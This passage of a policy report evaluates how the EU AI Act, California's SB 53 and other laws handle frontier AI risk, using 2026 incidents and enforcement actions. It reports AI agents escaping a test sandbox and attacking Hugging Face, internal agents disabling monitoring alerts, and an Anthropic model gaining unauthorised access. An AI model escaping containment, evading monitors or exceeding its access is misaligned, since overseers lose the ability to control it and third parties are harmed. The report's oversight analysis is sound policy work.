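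The EU can respond to some developments without a new law, for example by lowering the compute threshold or restricting a model. But OpenAI's automated researcher may work mainly inside the company, and the Act exempts models that a developer never places on the market. Changing that exemption would take a new law. The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, which was quick by EU standards. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose a change by late June 2027 to have it in force at the start of March 2028, even if companies got no time to prepare. California already requires summaries of the risks from internal use, so it is better placed than the EU to notice the problem, but no better placed to stop it.

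OpenAI could miss its target date, and developers have commercial reasons to announce ambitious goals. But a government that exercises due diligence should still plan for a timetable that a leading developer has published, particularly once the developer has met the first goal on it. The EU's two years between entry into force and enforcement already look long by this measure. At the rate the AI Security Institute has found, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows eightfold in two years.

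### The risk of fixing the wrong rules

The case for moving more slowly is that early rules may be bad. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie report, restates the evidence dilemma behind SB 53 and warns that a premature response could entrench ineffective policies. Even California's current choices in applying SB 53, such as how much detail safety frameworks must contain, may shape its approach for years.

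The EU and California have both already passed rules that needed correcting. From February 2025, the AI Act required companies to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Seventeen months later, legislators replaced this with a softer duty to support AI literacy, after companies complained that a strict standard didn't suit all of them. In California, SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow to cover the first break-ins by AI agents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, called the narrower law a mistake.

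These examples are a stronger argument against rules that are hard to change than against early rules. Companies spent some time and money on the literacy duty before legislators softened it, and California can still widen its definition. If California had passed no law in 2025, it would have had no frameworks or reporting system to build on when the incidents came. The counter-argument is stronger for the high-risk duties because they apply to thousands of ordinary businesses. Some of these would have spent heavily on compliance methods that later standards made obsolete. Frontier developers are few and wealthy, and they already test their models, so an imperfect rule costs them less.

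### The scores for timely action

| Jurisdiction | Strict reading | Loose reading | Main reason for the loose score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Not met | Partly met | The systemic-risk rules kept their dates, but the high-risk delay left a gap in protection |
| California | Not met | Met | Duties and penalties began on time, and the state has moved no deadline |

On the strict reading, both laws came too late. By allowing extra time for models released before August 2025, the EU acknowledged that models with systemic risk might already be on the market. If the Epoch AI projections that Park cites are right, training GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 took 38 and 50 times as much compute as the EU's threshold. Both models also exceeded California's threshold and came out before either law imposed any duties.

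On the loose reading, the EU scores "partly met", the same as South Korea, although the EU did not suspend enforcement of its rules on the most dangerous models. Under this reading, a state loses marks if it left a gap in protection when it moved a deadline, as the EU did for high-risk systems. On systemic risk alone, the EU could score "met", with a small deduction for the late Code.

California's rating of "met" is provisional and will fall to "partly met" if the state bodies miss their deadline of 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which begins to apply on the same day, fails the strict reading for the same reason as SB 53. It cannot yet be scored on the loose reading because it has no record.

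## Company reports, incidents and enforcement

A law that starts on time may still not produce the evidence needed for requirement (c). In 2026, a disputed model release, an outside review, break-ins by AI agents and a lawsuit tested whether the new laws produce it. The public learned most of what it did from the companies, outside reviewers and a suit under older Californian law, and very little from the reporting duties in the new statutes.

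### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 came less than six weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that this category required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If the allegation is right, OpenAI breached both its own framework and SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding.

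The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring the safeguards whenever a model has high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that they are required only when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

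Even if OpenAI's reading is right, outsiders cannot easily confirm that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company has no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling on the complaint has followed.

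The episode shows that publication has some value, since The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model fell under it. It could also have lawfully removed the ambiguity by amending the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. For requirement (c), the main failing is that ten months later no public authority has said whether the company complied.

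### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. On 20 October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

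METR's reasons for agreeing that the risk is low make its agreement less reassuring. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do much damage, each new model needs a new assessment, whereas a conclusion based on safeguards might still hold for a somewhat more capable model.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 allows companies to redact the documents it requires, so people who read only the published versions may also be too optimistic. A state inspector with full access could correct this, but SB 53 does not provide for one. METR can publish its opinion but cannot order Anthropic to improve its monitoring.

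### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents running on the models got out, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed its controls and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

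Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. According to the state's later lawsuit, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, a duty that is of limited use if the developer does not discover them.

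Warning signs may have appeared before the attack. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communication during testing in May and let training continue. If the law had required companies to report such near misses, the state might have learned of the problem two months before the attack. But it might also have received hundreds of reports of harmless events and overlooked the important one, so a near-miss rule needs officials who can tell them apart.

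OpenAI was not the only company affected. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in the same summer, also during testing.

### Which incidents SB 53 required developers to report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on the attack that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack must be reported under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, all of which require reports of "critical safety incidents".

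The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury | No: the public accounts describe no injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Almost certainly not: the known damage is far below $1 billion |
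| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skills, so this exclusion probably does not apply. It is harder to say whether the agents deceived anyone. An agent that finds an unguarded route to the internet has broken a control without misleading its developer, whereas one that disguises its messages to avoid a monitor has misled it. Even if the agents did deceive OpenAI, the deception must also have shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to decide whether it did, because it chooses whether to file a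 report.

A later disclosure fits the fourth kind better. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes the Attorney General's account, in which OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would have difficulty invoking the exclusion for tests, because these agents were at work inside the company. OpenAI may have filed a report with the state, but the public cannot check, because such reports are confidential.

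Anthropic's break-ins probably fall outside the definition. They caused no known injury, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic produced that assessment itself, and it would also have had to report the break-ins if they had met the definition.

If the Office keeps to Snow's view and no other incident qualified, its first annual report on critical safety incidents could list none for 2026, even though hundreds of AI agents attacked another company that July.

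*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the request in August, although it had opposed the law. With OpenAI, the law's sponsor and the governor all now favouring stronger rules, few people still defend the narrow definition.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from its models during experiments, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state argues that this made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

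The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the filing. The state says OpenAI obstructed its inquiry by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

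OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General, and would continue to do so. The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures* reports that Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter a week after filing the suit. No court has yet ruled on them.

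If the figures are right, the public had heard of about one incident in three. This does not prove that OpenAI hid the others, because the two counts may be based on different definitions of losing control, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. But SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report few, if any, of them to the state and none to the public.

#### Why the suit relies on older laws

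The complaint's title page cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law, in section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public bodies act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. SB 53 is not among the laws cited, and the complaint's first eight paragraphs don't mention it.

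The state does not explain this choice in its complaint, but its allegations suggest several reasons. The state says OpenAI falsely assured people that it tested its models under strict control, which fits a law against fraudulent business practices. It also says that any product connected to the internet could be at risk in a future incident, which fits a public nuisance claim. Neither law requires proof that anyone died or that the damage exceeded $1 billion. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, whereas SB 53's penalties would only punish past breaches.

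SB 53 could still support the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and made misleading statements about safety. If those policies are part of its published framework, or the statements concern catastrophic risk, the same conduct could also breach SB 53.

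Money is probably not the main reason for the choice. The state seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. If it instead counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers, the maximum would be $500 million. The state also asks the court to make OpenAI repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the practices.

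The Attorney General's investigation has produced the most informative figure so far about OpenAI's losses of control. The figure appeared in a public court filing, while SB 53's reporting system would have kept that information confidential. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for regular supervision because it presents one side's case, usually comes after the harm and concerns a company that officials have already decided to pursue. The state also says it still does not know the full number of incidents.

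### The AI Office's first enforcement steps

In August, the EU's AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the requests on 29 August, but the Commission did not publish the full list of recipients.

At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

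In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the requests concerned the summer's break-ins. The Office had sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These are sensible questions, since METR found weak monitoring at Anthropic and California alleges it at OpenAI.

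The two companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, and Huxiu points to the exemption for models that have not yet reached the market. According to the broadcaster KQED, OpenAI said the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol "and an even more capable pre-release model". The exemption would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on sale in the EU, but it would probably cover the pre-release model until OpenAI put it on the market. The Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

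The Office could still ask how OpenAI tests and secures the models it sells in Europe. A company that cannot contain one model in its test environment may have similar trouble with the next, which the Act covers once OpenAI releases it in Europe.

By early December the Commission had announced no fine, model evaluation or restriction over the incidents, and had published none of the companies' answers. Four months is a short time for an investigation into complex technology, so the lack of announced action is weak evidence of reluctance. The public knows that the Office is asking questions, which topics they cover and the names of a few recipients, but not whether any provider has fulfilled its duties under Article 55.

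### From single companies to the total risk

The strict reading of (c) requires a state to estimate the total risk from frontier models, and this evidence doesn't provide that estimate. The Midas Project's complaint concerns one release, METR's review concerns part of one company's report, and California's figures concern one company's tests. None of them shows whether the danger from other developers has risen or fallen.

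A state can add up incident counts, but the totals are easy to misread. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 0.8 per cent in 10,000 test runs but 0.008 per cent in a million. The count also depends on how many incidents the developer notices. If a company's monitoring caught half of all incidents one year and a quarter the next, its reported count could fall from 80 to 60 while the true number rose from 160 to 240. This could well happen. According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's own research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

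A second, independent search would let a state estimate how many incidents a developer had missed. Suppose the developer finds 50 incidents in its records, an outside team finds 40 in the same records, and 20 appear on both lists. The outside team found 20 of the developer's 50, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all incidents, the true total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The two lists together contain 70, so both searches missed about 30. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two searches miss incidents independently. But both would probably miss incidents that agents had hidden well, and the true total would then be higher than 100.

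To use this method, a state would need access to developers' records, a common definition of an incident and the number of test runs. SB 53 gives California none of these. The AI Office could use its powers to gather this data from providers within its reach, but it has announced no plan to do so.

### The scores for (c) in practice

On the strict reading, every state still fails (c). On the loose reading, the record changes one of the scores.

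| Jurisdiction | Score on paper | Score in practice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Partly met | Partly met | The AI Office is questioning providers but has published no findings |
| California | Partly met | Partly met | The Attorney General investigated and published figures, but relied on older laws |
| New York | Partly met | Not yet scored | The RAISE Act applies only from January 2027 |
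| South Korea | Partly met | Not met | The government believed that no model was covered, and it deferred most investigations |
| UK | Partly met | Partly met | The AI Security Institute tests models and publishes some results, with the developers' consent |

South Korea's score falls because its law can produce evidence only if a company has to submit a risk assessment, and no company has to if the government still believes that no model meets the Act's three tests. The score would rise again once the ministry began to receive assessments. Japan and China keep their scores, which are based on the text of their laws.

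California's score is the hardest to decide. SB 53 alone would barely deserve "partly met", because its reporting duty appears not to have covered the year's most prominent incident, and officials do not have to check the confidential summaries developers send them. But since paragraph 538 lets one measure make up for another, the Attorney General's use of consumer and nuisance law counts in California's favour. It does not raise the score to "met", because the state has investigated one company and says the company withheld most of what the state requested.

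The EU could improve its score without changing the law if the AI Office published its conclusions on each provider's compliance and kept only trade secrets and security details confidential.
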